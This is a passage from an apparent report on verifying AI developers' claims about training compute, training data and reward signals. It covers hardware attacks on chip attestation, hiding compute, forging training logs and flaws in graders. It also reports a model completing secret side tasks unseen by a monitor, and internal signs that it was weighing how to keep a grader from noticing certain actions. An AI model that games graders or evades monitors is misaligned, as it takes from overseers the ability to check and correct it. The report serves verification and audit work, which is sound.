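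A hidden data centre also creates more potential whistleblowers than a hidden run, because it needs builders, maintenance staff, suppliers and accountants as well as AI researchers. Baker and colleagues counted 529 named contributors to Llama 3, and that list probably leaves out many such workers. An unusual hiding place may involve even more outsiders. For example, a developer that builds its data centre underwater to avoid detection by satellite may have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and someone there might report it. There will be fewer potential whistleblowers if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

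### What it would add if chips signed for their own work

Attestation would let the verifier get a record of what the chips did from the chips themselves, rather than infer it from outside with sensors and registers. A chip with secure boot checks at startup that its system software is an approved version. The chip also holds a secret signing key that its owner is not supposed to be able to read. The approved software could record each job and use the key to sign a certificate of which code and data produced which weights. The verifier would check the signature and compare the certificate with the developer's account.

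Ordinary certificates can only support a claim that a developer used at least a certain amount of compute, since the developer could show some certificates and delete the rest. Baker and colleagues therefore outline a version in which the software must produce a certificate for every job and the owner cannot remove any without being noticed. The verifier could then add up the certificates to get an upper limit on the compute used on those chips, without having to guess their utilization.

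This would still provide no information about chips outside the scheme. One remedy is to build chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a licence, so a secret data centre would soon become useless. But whoever issues the licences could also disable another country's AI industry, so Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to agree before anyone can do that.

Published attacks on hardware weaken the case for relying on attestation. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, sometimes with very small budgets. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's chip security technologies. An attacker who can extract the signing key or make the chip run altered software may be able to sign records of work that never happened or omit work that did. The developer is well placed to try because it has the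 chips in its own building for years.

A developer who extracts the key from a chip can forge valid signatures, even if the cryptography is unbreakable. Manufacturers can't repair some flaws after a chip has left the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. However, they note that some products have become much harder to break, and that existing features might be secure enough.

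Cankaya objects that attestation requires trust in everyone who designed and made the chip, and that a government is unlikely to trust its rival's suppliers. This objection would remain even if researchers stopped finding flaws. Cankaya would have each side use its own simple devices, repeat important calculations on several of them, and guard the equipment physically.

### What counts as training compute

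Even with a perfect record of every chip, the developer's compute figure could still be disputed, because the figure depends on which operations count as training. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, and its recitals mention activities intended to improve the model before release. Erben and colleagues turn this into a test that counts a computation if it either directly updated the final model's weights or created training inputs that depended on the model's current state.

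The second question concerns rollouts, the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning. Generating them can take far more compute than updating the model's weights. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it. A developer that counted only the updates in this case would report less than a five-hundredth of the total.

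Suppose the invented developer's model had the history below. Every other model in it is the same size as the developer's, and each figure comes from the formulas above. In distillation, the new model learns from the probabilities that a finished model, called the teacher, assigns to each possible next token.

| Computation | FLOP | Does it count for Erben and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
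| Writing 2 trillion tokens of rollouts and training on them | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Running a teacher on 2 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Writing 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, of which 1 trillion went into pre-training | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Failed runs, a quarter as large as the main one | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training the teacher | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |

The items that count add up to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and all six add up to about 10²⁶. The developer could still make a reasonable case for declaring 3.8 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues would let it leave smaller items out of its detailed accounts if together they make up less than 20% of the total, and the rollouts and the teacher make up about 18%.

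Erben and colleagues leave out failed runs because the developer learns something general from them, much as it does from earlier research, and the runs don't contribute to the released weights. They leave out generating synthetic text because other models could use the same text, and because an outsider often cannot tell which model wrote it or how many drafts the developer threw away. But they acknowledge that the Act's own recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Excluding it would also let a developer keep compute out of the count by generating text with a larger secret model. Erben and colleagues say that distillation needs further thought too.

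The definition affects which trace the verifier can use. Power meters and chip logs cover everything that ran on the developer's machines, whatever its purpose, but nothing that ran elsewhere. If the developer bought synthetic text from another company, its own logs would not include the compute used to generate that text. The formula based on the model can separate one kind of training from another, but only if the verifier knows about each kind. The two estimates may therefore disagree because of a long series of rollouts or failed runs, even if the developer's claim is honest.

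Any exclusion from the compute total gives a dishonest developer a way to underreport, for example by describing a useful run as a failed experiment. The verifier would have to check that the released model contains no weights from that run and was not trained on text generated by that run's model. Counting all compute would be easier to enforce, but it would penalise developers that experiment more, and the total would be a less reliable guide to what the released model can do.

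### How small a hidden run could still matter

The proposals differ mainly in how much undeclared compute they would tolerate. Erben and colleagues can accept an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two, because they want to sort models into classes whose limits are ten times apart. Baker and colleagues aim to catch thousands of advanced chips working for several months, and argue that looking for much smaller jobs would require more precise methods and more intrusion into ordinary computing. At the low end of what they aim to catch, 2,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilization would do about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the invented developer's declared run.

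Harack and colleagues deliberately make more pessimistic assumptions. They suppose developers can spread one training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres too. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data centre computations cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would require special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, checked by both sides, for analysing confidential data.

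Cankaya goes further and argues that a model's total training FLOP is not enough to tell whether anyone is breaking the rules. Under this proposal, the system should be able to identify every forward pass (each time a model processes an input), although the verifier would examine only a sample. A cheat would risk exposure with each hidden job. If the checks had a 5% chance of exposing an undeclared job on any given day, a 68-day job would have only about a 3% chance of escaping detection.

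A developer is much less likely to be caught hiding a short job than a long one. Erben and colleagues make an educated guess that fine-tuning Meta's largest model on chosen examples took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training. The hypothetical developer's cluster could do that in about 15 hours, and at the same 5% daily chance of detection, the job would have at least a 95% chance of going unnoticed. The extra compute would barely change the declared total, but it could still change what the model can do, since a developer that starts from a strong model may need little compute to add a dangerous skill.

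Two kinds of experiment would help settle the disagreement. Researchers could start from strong existing models and measure how much dangerous capability they can add with 10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP. A verification team could also try to account for all the chips in a working data centre while another team hides jobs of different sizes there, which would show the smallest job the checks reliably catch. If that job is smaller than the smallest one that adds dangerous capability, a limit on undeclared compute could be worth enforcing. Researchers would have to repeat the first experiment regularly, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires.

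## Claims about which data went in and which stayed out

The hypothetical developer could train its model on about 144 billion tokens in a hidden 15-hour fine-tuning job. Records from the chips might show that the job took place, but the verifier would need evidence about the data itself to find out what the tokens contained.

Outsiders, such as a newspaper suing over its articles, often claim that a certain text went into training. Developers more often claim that a text stayed out. The newspaper's claim is easier to support in one respect, because a model may retain traces of a text it trained on.

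### Testing a model for traces of a text

Membership inference tries to guess whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Like the memorization test of Choi and colleagues, it relies on models predicting their training data slightly better than other text. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text and classifies the text as training data if the loss is below a fixed threshold. But some texts are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them. Later versions therefore estimate what the loss would be with and without the text in the training data, and check which estimate fits the measured loss better.

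Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that these tests cannot convince a third party, such as a judge, that a company used somebody's data. The owner of the data would have to show that her test rarely accuses an innocent developer. The chance of a wrong accusation is the false-positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\big[T(f,x) \in S\big]$$

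Here x is the disputed text, D₀ is the developer's dataset without x, and f is a model trained on D₀. T is the test score, such as the loss on x, and S is the range of scores that the owner of the text treats as proof. To measure how often models trained without x score in S, the owner would have to train many such models and count those that do. For a commercial model, she knows neither the dataset nor the exact training procedure, and she could not afford the training runs anyway.

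Researchers have also tried to estimate the rate by running the test on articles published after the developer had finished training. If the test flags hardly any of them, the reason may be only that they mention newer events, which makes them harder for the model to predict. Comparing articles from just before and just after the model's cutoff date is fairer, but it can support claims only about articles from that short period. The developer may also have copied the newspaper's site a year before the cutoff, in which case the articles from just before the cutoff would never have been in the data.

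A writer could instead compare her published text with drafts that nobody else has seen. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it would have trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about him. For a fair comparison, somebody would have to change the name everywhere on the web and train the model again.

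Membership inference tests are also more likely to wrongly flag an unused record if it closely resembles a used one. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) studied tests with a low false-positive rate over a whole dataset and found that the rate was up to several thousand times higher on such records. A developer in court could therefore show the judge many similar records that it certainly had not used but that the test would also flag. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can identify the kind of data a model has memorized but not the exact record. They would use the tests to guide an investigation and other evidence to prove the case.

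A verifier with unlimited money and access could pay for the missing training runs. But she would need the developer's real dataset and would have to know it was complete. If she could establish that, she could search the dataset for the text and would not need membership inference.

### Canaries, watermarks and extraction

The newspaper can do without other models if it plants a random string in its articles before the developer collects them. Suppose it lists 1,000 strings of letters and digits and picks one with a random number generator, so that each is equally likely to be chosen. It hides that string in the code of a web page, where hardly anyone except an automated crawler will read it. Researchers call such a string a canary. When the developer releases its model, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them.

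If the model did not train on the canary, its ranking cannot depend on the newspaper's random choice. Some string will come first, but the chance that the newspaper happened to pick that one is 1 in 1,000. So if the newspaper accepts only a first place as proof, its false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues prove the general rule. If the owner accepts any rank up to k in a set X of possible strings, then

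$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|X|}$$

because at most k strings can occupy the first k places. Accepting any place in the top ten would raise the rate to 1%. The rule holds for every model, whatever data and methods the developer used, so the newspaper does not need to know them.

The judge needs to know that the newspaper chose the string before seeing the ranking. The newspaper could prove this by first publishing a commitment to the list and the chosen string. It should also decide beforehand which canaries to test. If it plants canaries in 1,000 articles, each chosen from its own list of 1,000 strings, it should expect one to rank first by luck even if the developer used none of the articles. If it names two canaries in advance, the chance that both rank first by luck is one in a million.

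A low rank proves much less, because the developer may have stripped out hidden code before training, or the model may have seen the string too rarely to remember it. Also, once crawlers have copied an article, nobody can add a canary to those copies.

A watermark spreads the random choice across a whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the publisher's software slightly favours green tokens. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the preference. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage has 28 green tokens where ordinary writing would have about 9. The probability of this happening by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. They note that the method can work even if only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. But 5% of the invented developer's pre-training data would be 780 billion tokens, far more than most publishers own.

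The owner can also try to make the model reproduce her text. If there are many plausible continuations, all about equally likely, the false-positive rate is roughly the number of prompts she tries divided by the number of plausible continuations. With 1,000 prompts and a billion plausible continuations, it would be one in a million. Nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly, so researchers ask for a long output, such as 50 tokens, from a short prompt that does not give the answer away. In *The New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI, the evidence included a prompt from the opening of an article, which ChatGPT continued in the article's own words. Such a match is strong evidence that the words were in the training data, though the developer may have taken them from a copy on another site.

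*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes using planted signals to enforce a licence. A public trust would supply training data to developers and hide secret prompts and replies in it. A model that gave the secret replies would almost certainly have trained on the trust's data. But the replies would not reveal whether the developer had also added text it collected itself. Chan and colleagues therefore treat "no other data" as a separate problem, for which they would examine the training transcript.

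### How different data can produce the same weights

A training transcript can show that a document was left out only if the developer could not have written an equally convincing transcript with different documents in it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that developers often could write one. They were studying unlearning, where a company removes the influence of someone's data from a trained model, for example because that person has withdrawn permission.

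Take a model with a single weight, which now stands at 5, and a batch of two records, A and B. The gradient for A is 1 and the gradient for B is 3. Training uses the average, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves to 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 4.8. Two other records, C and D, each have a gradient of 2. Since

$$\frac{1+3}{2} = \frac{2+2}{2} = 2$$

a batch of C and D also moves the weight to 4.8. If the developer had promised not to use B, it could train on A and B and write C and D in the log. A verifier who repeated the step would get 4.8 and find nothing wrong.

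In a real model, the substitute batch has to match the update to every weight at once, which is much harder. But the match only has to be close if the verifier tolerates small differences between results from different machines. Thudi and colleagues draw many random batches without the unwanted record, compute the update for each, and keep the batch whose update is closest to the original. The developer already has the true log of the whole run, so it needs to change only the steps that used the record.

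Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, used this method to show how a company could deny a correct accusation. After a membership test correctly identifies a training record, the company produces a substitute log in which that record never appears. This worked for at least 98.8% of the training records in one standard collection of small images and at least 87.8% in another. It failed for outliers, which are records unlike anything else in the data. A paper on growing a dangerous virus might be an outlier in a collection of news articles, but probably not among thousands of ordinary virology papers.

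Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor a training log can prove that a company did not train on a given record. An auditor can at most confirm that the company followed a particular procedure, and only if that procedure allows outside scrutiny.

This result has different implications for privacy and safety. A person who withdrew her medical records cares whether the company used them, even if other records would have led to the same model. A verifier who is worried about pathogens cares more about what the model can do. If harmless documents could produce the same weights, the model would have the same abilities whichever documents the developer used. The verifier would therefore be wrong to conclude from a log of harmless documents that the model could not have learned anything dangerous.

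### Fixing the batches first

A forger needs to choose the substitute batch after seeing the update it must match. The protocol of Choi and colleagues prevents this by computing the seed, which sets the order of the data, from the dataset itself. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a design for proving unlearning in zero knowledge, uses a verifiable random function, which produces random numbers that the developer cannot choose and anyone can check. A developer that trained on A and B could then succeed in a forgery only if the batch it had already committed to happened to give the same update.

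Near-copies remain a problem for *zkUnlearner*. If the dataset contains a second record with almost the same gradient as the forbidden one, either can replace the other in any batch, even a randomly chosen one. The design therefore flags suspiciously similar records. The problem is less serious for the claim about pathogens, because including a near-copy of a forbidden paper would usually break the promise too, and the verifier could find the copy in the committed data.

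Even without commitments, later researchers found substitution harder than the first experiments suggested. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which no other batch can produce exactly the same update. A verifier can check these conditions efficiently on a saved checkpoint. Every checkpoint the researchers sampled met them, including some that the earlier method would have classed as forgeable. The results differ because the earlier method accepted updates that matched within a small error. Baluta and colleagues found that such errors grow during training until the final models are noticeably different. Baluta has presented the test as a way for courts to settle artists' claims that companies trained on their work.

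The verifier can insist on an exact match only if she can reproduce the developer's arithmetic exactly. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) examined how well forgers would do if she had to allow for hardware noise. They measured the noise by repeating the training steps of four small models, then tried known substitution methods and compared the resulting errors with the noise. The results depended on how much of the batch the forger replaced and on the number format. One format was bfloat16, which saves memory by keeping fewer digits.

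| What the forger replaces | Number format | Forger's error compared with the largest hardware noise |
|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | float32 or float16 | At least 10,000 times as large |
| The whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times as large |
| One record in 100 | bfloat16 | About equal to 10 times as large |

Suliman and colleagues conclude that a well-informed verifier would detect the existing forgery methods. But the last row most closely resembles large language model training. Developers commonly use bfloat16, and one document is usually a much smaller part of a batch than one record in 100. The smaller its share, the less a substitution changes the batch's gradient. Substitution is also easier if the model already predicts the record well, because the record's gradient is then small. The largest model in these experiments had only 5.7 million parameters, so they do not show how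 well a forger would do with a model of 405 billion parameters.

The right tolerance also depends on the hardware. For one of the small models, the noise was about 10⁻⁸ when the verifier used the same type of GPU as the developer, but could reach 10⁻⁶ when she used another type. If she raised the tolerance a hundredfold to avoid rejecting honest developers with different hardware, she would also accept forgeries with errors a hundred times as large.

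Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, offer a mathematical reason why substitutes are rare. Under some assumptions about the model, the volume of the set of records that could replace a given record to within an error ε shrinks in proportion to

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where d is the number of values that describe a record, and r is the number of directions in which a record can change with little effect on the gradient. If ε is 0.01 and d − r is 20, this factor is 10⁻²⁰, so a forger would practically never find a substitute by drawing records at random. A clever forger would search for one instead, and Dixit and colleagues show that a suitable substitute need not resemble the original. They expect it to look unnatural, however, so that statistical tests on the reported batches could expose it. Their formula treats records as points in a continuous space, which suits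 images better than text.

These findings are compatible with the argument of Thudi and colleagues, which is strongest when the developer writes the log after the run and the verifier accepts near matches. If the developer commits to its data and seed before the run, and the verifier can reproduce every step bit for bit, the developer has almost no opportunity to substitute other data. A verifier with unlimited money could then establish which documents the declared run used and which it did not.

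### What it could mean to have removed the pathogen documents

Depending on how strongly the verifier reads it, the invented developer's data claim could mean that:

1. every document in the committed dataset passed a stated filter,
2. the developer used no data outside the committed dataset, or
3. nothing in the data teaches the subject.

The claim about the filter is fully verifiable in principle. The verifier runs the same filter on every committed document and looks for any that fail. She needs the developer's exact filter version and threshold, but the search is finite and takes far less computing power than training.

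Even if every document in the training data passed the developer's filter, some may still deal with dangerous pathogens. Suppose the documents average 1,000 tokens, so that 15.6 trillion tokens make 15.6 billion documents. If one document in 100,000 originally dealt with dangerous pathogens, a filter that caught 99% of those 156,000 documents would miss 1,560. To have a 95% chance of finding one by reading documents at random, the verifier would need to read about 30 million. She would do better to run other filters on the same data, including ones the developer has never seen. Because the commitment fixes the data, she could repeat the search years later with a better filter.

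To check the claim that the developer used no other data, a verifier has to repeat the whole run exactly, from random starting weights to the released model. Checking a sample of steps is not enough, and the memorization tests of Choi and colleagues, which take little compute, miss small additions. Even very small additions or changes to the data can alter a model. Chan and colleagues cite an attack on image-captioning data that needed to modify only 0.01% of a dataset.

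If a second model wrote some of the data, even an exact repeat of the run would not reveal how the developer had trained that model. If that model had trained on the pathogen papers and then written biology exercises, the transcript would contain the exercises but not the papers. Whether the exercises matter depends on what they teach, which the strongest reading of the claim addresses.

### Whether filtered data still teaches the subject

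*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the pre-training data greatly reduced a language model's knowledge of topics used as a proxy for biological threats, without reducing its general knowledge. The filtered model did no better than chance when it had to complete statements without a list of possible answers. On multiple-choice questions, it scored lower than an unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts how an already trained model processes harmful material internally. The filtered model may have used ordinary biology to rule out some of the wrong answers.

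*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment with models trained on protein sequences. The researchers removed all viral proteins and their evolutionary relatives from the training data. Models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters became worse at predicting viral proteins but no worse at predicting other proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

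These studies support the developer's decision to filter, because they show that leaving documents out can create a gap in what a model knows, but they do not show that the gap is complete. A test can refute the claim that nothing in the data teaches the subject, since a model that gives correct instructions for growing a pathogen must have learned enough from the data to do so. If the model fails the test, the claim could still be false, because the verifier might have asked the wrong questions or the model might need only a few more facts.

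How easily a model can regain the knowledge therefore matters. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, strict filtering is the hardest to undo of the safeguards developed for models with public weights. Undoing it takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning than undoing safeguards added after pre-training. Even so, the study cites a filtered language model with 6.9 billion parameters that regained the lost performance after at most 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens.

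The invented developer's cluster could train on 305 million tokens, or 0.002% of its pre-training data, in about two minutes. Recovery took more training in the larger protein models, so a model of 405 billion parameters might need more tokens, but even a hundred times as many would take only a little over three hours. The benefit of a good filter therefore depends heavily on the claim that no other data was used, and a verifier who has confirmed only the filter knows little about the released model.

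There is also no sharp line between teaching the subject and teaching the biology around it. An ordinary textbook explains how to grow harmless viruses, and much of that applies to dangerous ones. The developer could make its claim checkable by specifying a test result, such as the model doing no better than chance on a certain set of questions, even after fine-tuning on a stated number of tokens. The verifier could confirm that, but it is a claim about the model's abilities, which she could test without knowing anything about the original data.

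### Who or what wrote the data

An experiment by Cloud and colleagues in 2025 suggests that filtering documents by their content may not be enough to keep a trait out of a model. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, the researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a student model on the lists. Although the lists never mentioned cats, the student sometimes took on the obsession, and might begin its answer with "Purrfect!" when asked about its favourite animal.

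Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They found it reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models through OpenAI's service, and also found it in an open model with 7 billion parameters. Another group reported it in a model with 4 billion. A filter for text about cats would have passed every list of numbers, so the developer could truthfully say it had screened all the data and still release a model with the unwanted trait.

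It is unclear how widely this applies. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. If that is correct, pre-training is less of a concern, because it changes all the weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the explanation covers the results with GPT-4o. A fondness for cats is also much simpler than a laboratory procedure, so a list of numbers that can pass on that fondness might not be able to pass on a procedure.

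The finding still gives the verifier a reason to check where each document came from, and a commitment to the text does not establish who wrote it. If the developer says that a certain model wrote a text, she can test this by generating it again from the model's weights, the prompt and the random seed. An exact match over several pages would leave little doubt that the claim is true. But if she is worried about what that model might have passed on, she also has to verify its training data, and then the training data of any model that wrote part of it.

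A verifier has no similar test for a claim that a person wrote the text. A dated library copy from before language models could write fluent prose would be good evidence. A web page from last year could contain either a person's own words or a chatbot's output. A watermark could reveal the chatbot, but many texts written by models have none. The public summaries of training data that the EU requires would not help, because they describe sources and not individual authors.

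Developers often don't know whether a model wrote the web pages in their training data. A developer can give the verifier every file and access to every employee, but the people who know how a page was written work elsewhere. The claim that no model wrote any of the training data is therefore unverifiable, even in principle, for most recent web text, although the verifier may be able to confirm exactly which pages the developer used.

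### Experiments that would settle the dispute

The disagreement over substitution persists partly because nobody in these studies has tried it on a large language model. Researchers could give forgers the complete record of a training run for a model with several billion parameters and ask them to replace one document with other natural-looking text. The forgers should face one verifier who allows for hardware noise and another who repeats every step exactly. If they succeeded only against the first, verifiers would have to require exact arithmetic for any claim that a document stayed out. If they could also beat exact repetition with batches fixed in advance, even a complete and committed transcript would not prove that the developer had left the document out.

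To test the claim about teaching, researchers could train models of several sizes on strictly filtered data, and train others on the same data plus text that passes the filter but was written by a model that knows the forbidden subject. They would need to compare LoRA with training that changes all the weights, and test for technical knowledge as well as preferences. If the added text made no difference at any size, the developer could rely on screening the content of its synthetic data. If the added text restored some of the missing knowledge, a claim to have removed the pathogen documents would also have to cover the training of every model that wrote part of the data.

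## Claims about objectives and reward signals

To check the hypothetical developer's claim that no reward signal ever depended on the chain of thought, a verifier needs to see how each score in reinforcement learning was produced. Even a complete record of the training data would not be enough.

### What the developer could record

Take one episode, meaning one attempt by the model at one task. The model receives a prompt q, writes a chain of thought c and gives an output o. A piece of ordinary software, b, then assembles the text that the grader will receive, and the grader g returns a score:

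$$r = g\big(b(q, c, o)\big)$$

The developer could save everything in this formula, including the code of b and g, the exact text sent to the grader, and the score. If the grader is a model, the record also has to contain its weights and instructions. The reward claim depends mainly on b, which should leave out c.

Many graders learn from people. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer trains a reward model (also called a preference model) to predict their choices. In the usual version,

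$$\Pr[\text{rater prefers } A \text{ to } B] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

so if A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. The record of such a grader would need the instructions to the raters, the pairs they saw and the choices they made.

*Reliable validation of Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Müller-Brockhausen, Plaat and Preuss, 2022) proposed keeping records of this kind before language models made the question urgent. It called for researchers to publish the episodes behind the reward curves in their papers on game-playing programs, because reviewers could rarely reproduce a curve and had to take it on trust. For the video game Pong, a minimal record took 8 megabytes, compared with 94 gigabytes for a full one.

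### Running the grader again

Once the developer has committed to b, g and the saved episodes, a verifier can check any score by recomputing it. She picks episodes at random, runs b on the saved texts, and confirms that the output matches the text the grader supposedly received. Then she runs the grader and compares its scores with the recorded ones. This is quick if the grader only compares a number with the right answer. If the grader is a large model, she needs the same control over rounding and random seeds as when she repeats training steps. She also has to repeat some of the updates, because the training software could have used scores other than the recorded ones. She can do all of this given full access, so the claim that a certain grader gave certain scores, and that training used them, is verifiable in principle.

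It is harder to establish that the episodes are real. Baker and colleagues note that the safeguard of a random data order does not apply here, so the verifier has to regenerate some of the answers.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system with a similar check. Their company, Prime Intellect, used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model on answers that outside contributors generated on their own machines. Each machine fingerprinted the model's internal activations every 32 tokens, which slowed it by only about 1%. A trusted validator then processed the finished text in one pass, which can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, and compared the resulting activations with the fingerprints. A seed determined which tasks each machine received, so contributors couldn't choose easy ones. The validators also checked the token probabilities,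 because a contributor might generate the text with a small model and use the large one only for the fingerprints.

These checks protected the developer from its contributors. An outside verifier would need validators that she controls. The checks on the rewards that contributors reported were also weaker than those on the text. Jaghouar and colleagues describe only a check that the rewards fell within set bounds, so a contributor who reported full marks for a wrong answer would pass. Since the tasks were mathematics and programming, a validator could have caught this by running the grader again.

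The system also has a complication that does not arise in pre-training, because contributors saved time by generating answers with slightly outdated weights while the central machines continued training. A transcript of such a run has to record which weights were used to generate each answer, or an honest developer will fail the check.

Episodes that involve outside systems are harder to repeat. Many tasks now let a model search the web, operate other programs or send questions to another company's model. If the verifier repeats an episode a year later, the search results will have changed, and the model may act differently as a result. The developer can save the original replies for the verifier to reuse, but then the verifier has to trust the developer's copy, unless the outside system signed its replies. This problem matters less for the claim about the chain of thought, because the verifier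 can see what b passed to the grader regardless of what the search engine returned.

### Two developers that graded the reasoning by accident

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that some of their graders had received the chain of thought, which both companies had meant to withhold. OpenAI states that it aims to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to the chain of thought.

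Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports a technical error that gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes all involved operating programs through a graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases, preference models also received the chain of thought. The same error had affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic did not give the share of episodes affected for either.

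Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In one test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and it did just as well, which suggests that it was not hiding a code in the wording. In another test, models try to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In episodes with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also reports that, in a few training episodes, the model's internal activations showed signs that it was considering how a grader would score its work and, in one of them, how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. None of this appeared in the written reasoning.

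Anthropic had made similar errors before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate fault that exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic noticed and reported that fault but missed the much larger one in the same model. Graders had also seen the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because the company had not made clear whether it wanted to prevent this.

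In the same post, Redwood, a nonprofit that studies the risks of misaligned AI, praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its own models' reasoning out of grading. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it had not fully succeeded. It had built an automated system to detect graded reasoning and had run it on the records of earlier training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that the scan found some language-model graders had been able to read the chain of thought during the training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes.

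If an OpenAI executive had signed the invented developer's reward claim in early 2026, the executive would probably have believed it, but it would have been false. Interviews would not have helped an auditor much, because employees would have told her what they believed. The evidence was in the graders' inputs, which nobody had examined carefully enough.

### What an audit of the inputs can catch

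Redwood Research suggests a simple audit in which someone reads 100 random examples of the exact text graders received. The chance of seeing at least one fault is calculated the same way as for false segments.

| Share of episodes with the fault | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
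| 0.01% (upper limit for the smaller fault in Opus 4.6) | 1% | 10% | 95% |

An afternoon of reading would therefore almost certainly have uncovered the error in Mythos Preview, if the reader knew the chain of thought was not supposed to be there. Redwood estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks. The audit would probably have missed the smaller fault. Redwood thinks that fault might still have affected the model's behaviour, and suggests that auditors look hardest at the most influential parts of training, such as the end.

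An auditor can find these faults more reliably by considering how they arise. Redwood guesses that many teams build tasks in parallel and that any of them can make the mistake, which would fit with Anthropic's error affecting only three kinds of task. Suppose a developer uses 2,000 training environments (sets of tasks with their own software), and the code b is wrong in one that supplies 0.01% of the episodes. If the auditor reads 2,000 random episodes, she has an 18% chance of finding the fault. If she instead reads one episode from each environment, she is certain to find it, as long as it affects every episode in that environment.

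She also doesn't have to rely on reading, because a program can search every saved grader input for passages from the matching chain of thought. This is a finite search through text the developer already has, but it could miss a summary or translation of the reasoning, or a number calculated from it.

Redwood's other proposal covers these cases too. The auditor takes a finished episode, changes only the chain of thought, and runs the reward code again:

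$$\Delta = g\big(b(q, c', o)\big) - g\big(b(q, c, o)\big)$$

Here c′ is the altered reasoning. If the score changes, some part of the reward code depends on the reasoning, even if the auditor can't find which part. Some graders give the same episode slightly different scores each time, so she first grades the unaltered episode several times, then looks for changes larger than the normal variation.

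The result depends on what she writes in c′. A grader that penalises only admissions of cheating may give the same score when she shortens the reasoning or swaps it for another harmless passage. She might detect the penalty by inserting a sentence such as "I will delete the failing test", but she cannot try every sentence, so an unchanged score is weaker evidence than a changed one.

A verifier with an unlimited budget could remove the chain of thought from every episode in the run and recompute all the scores. If she controls the randomness exactly and every score matches the recorded one, training received the same scores that graders without access to the chain of thought would have given. This conclusion holds for the recorded episodes even if some graders received the chain of thought and ignored it.

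### OpenAI's tests of the consequences

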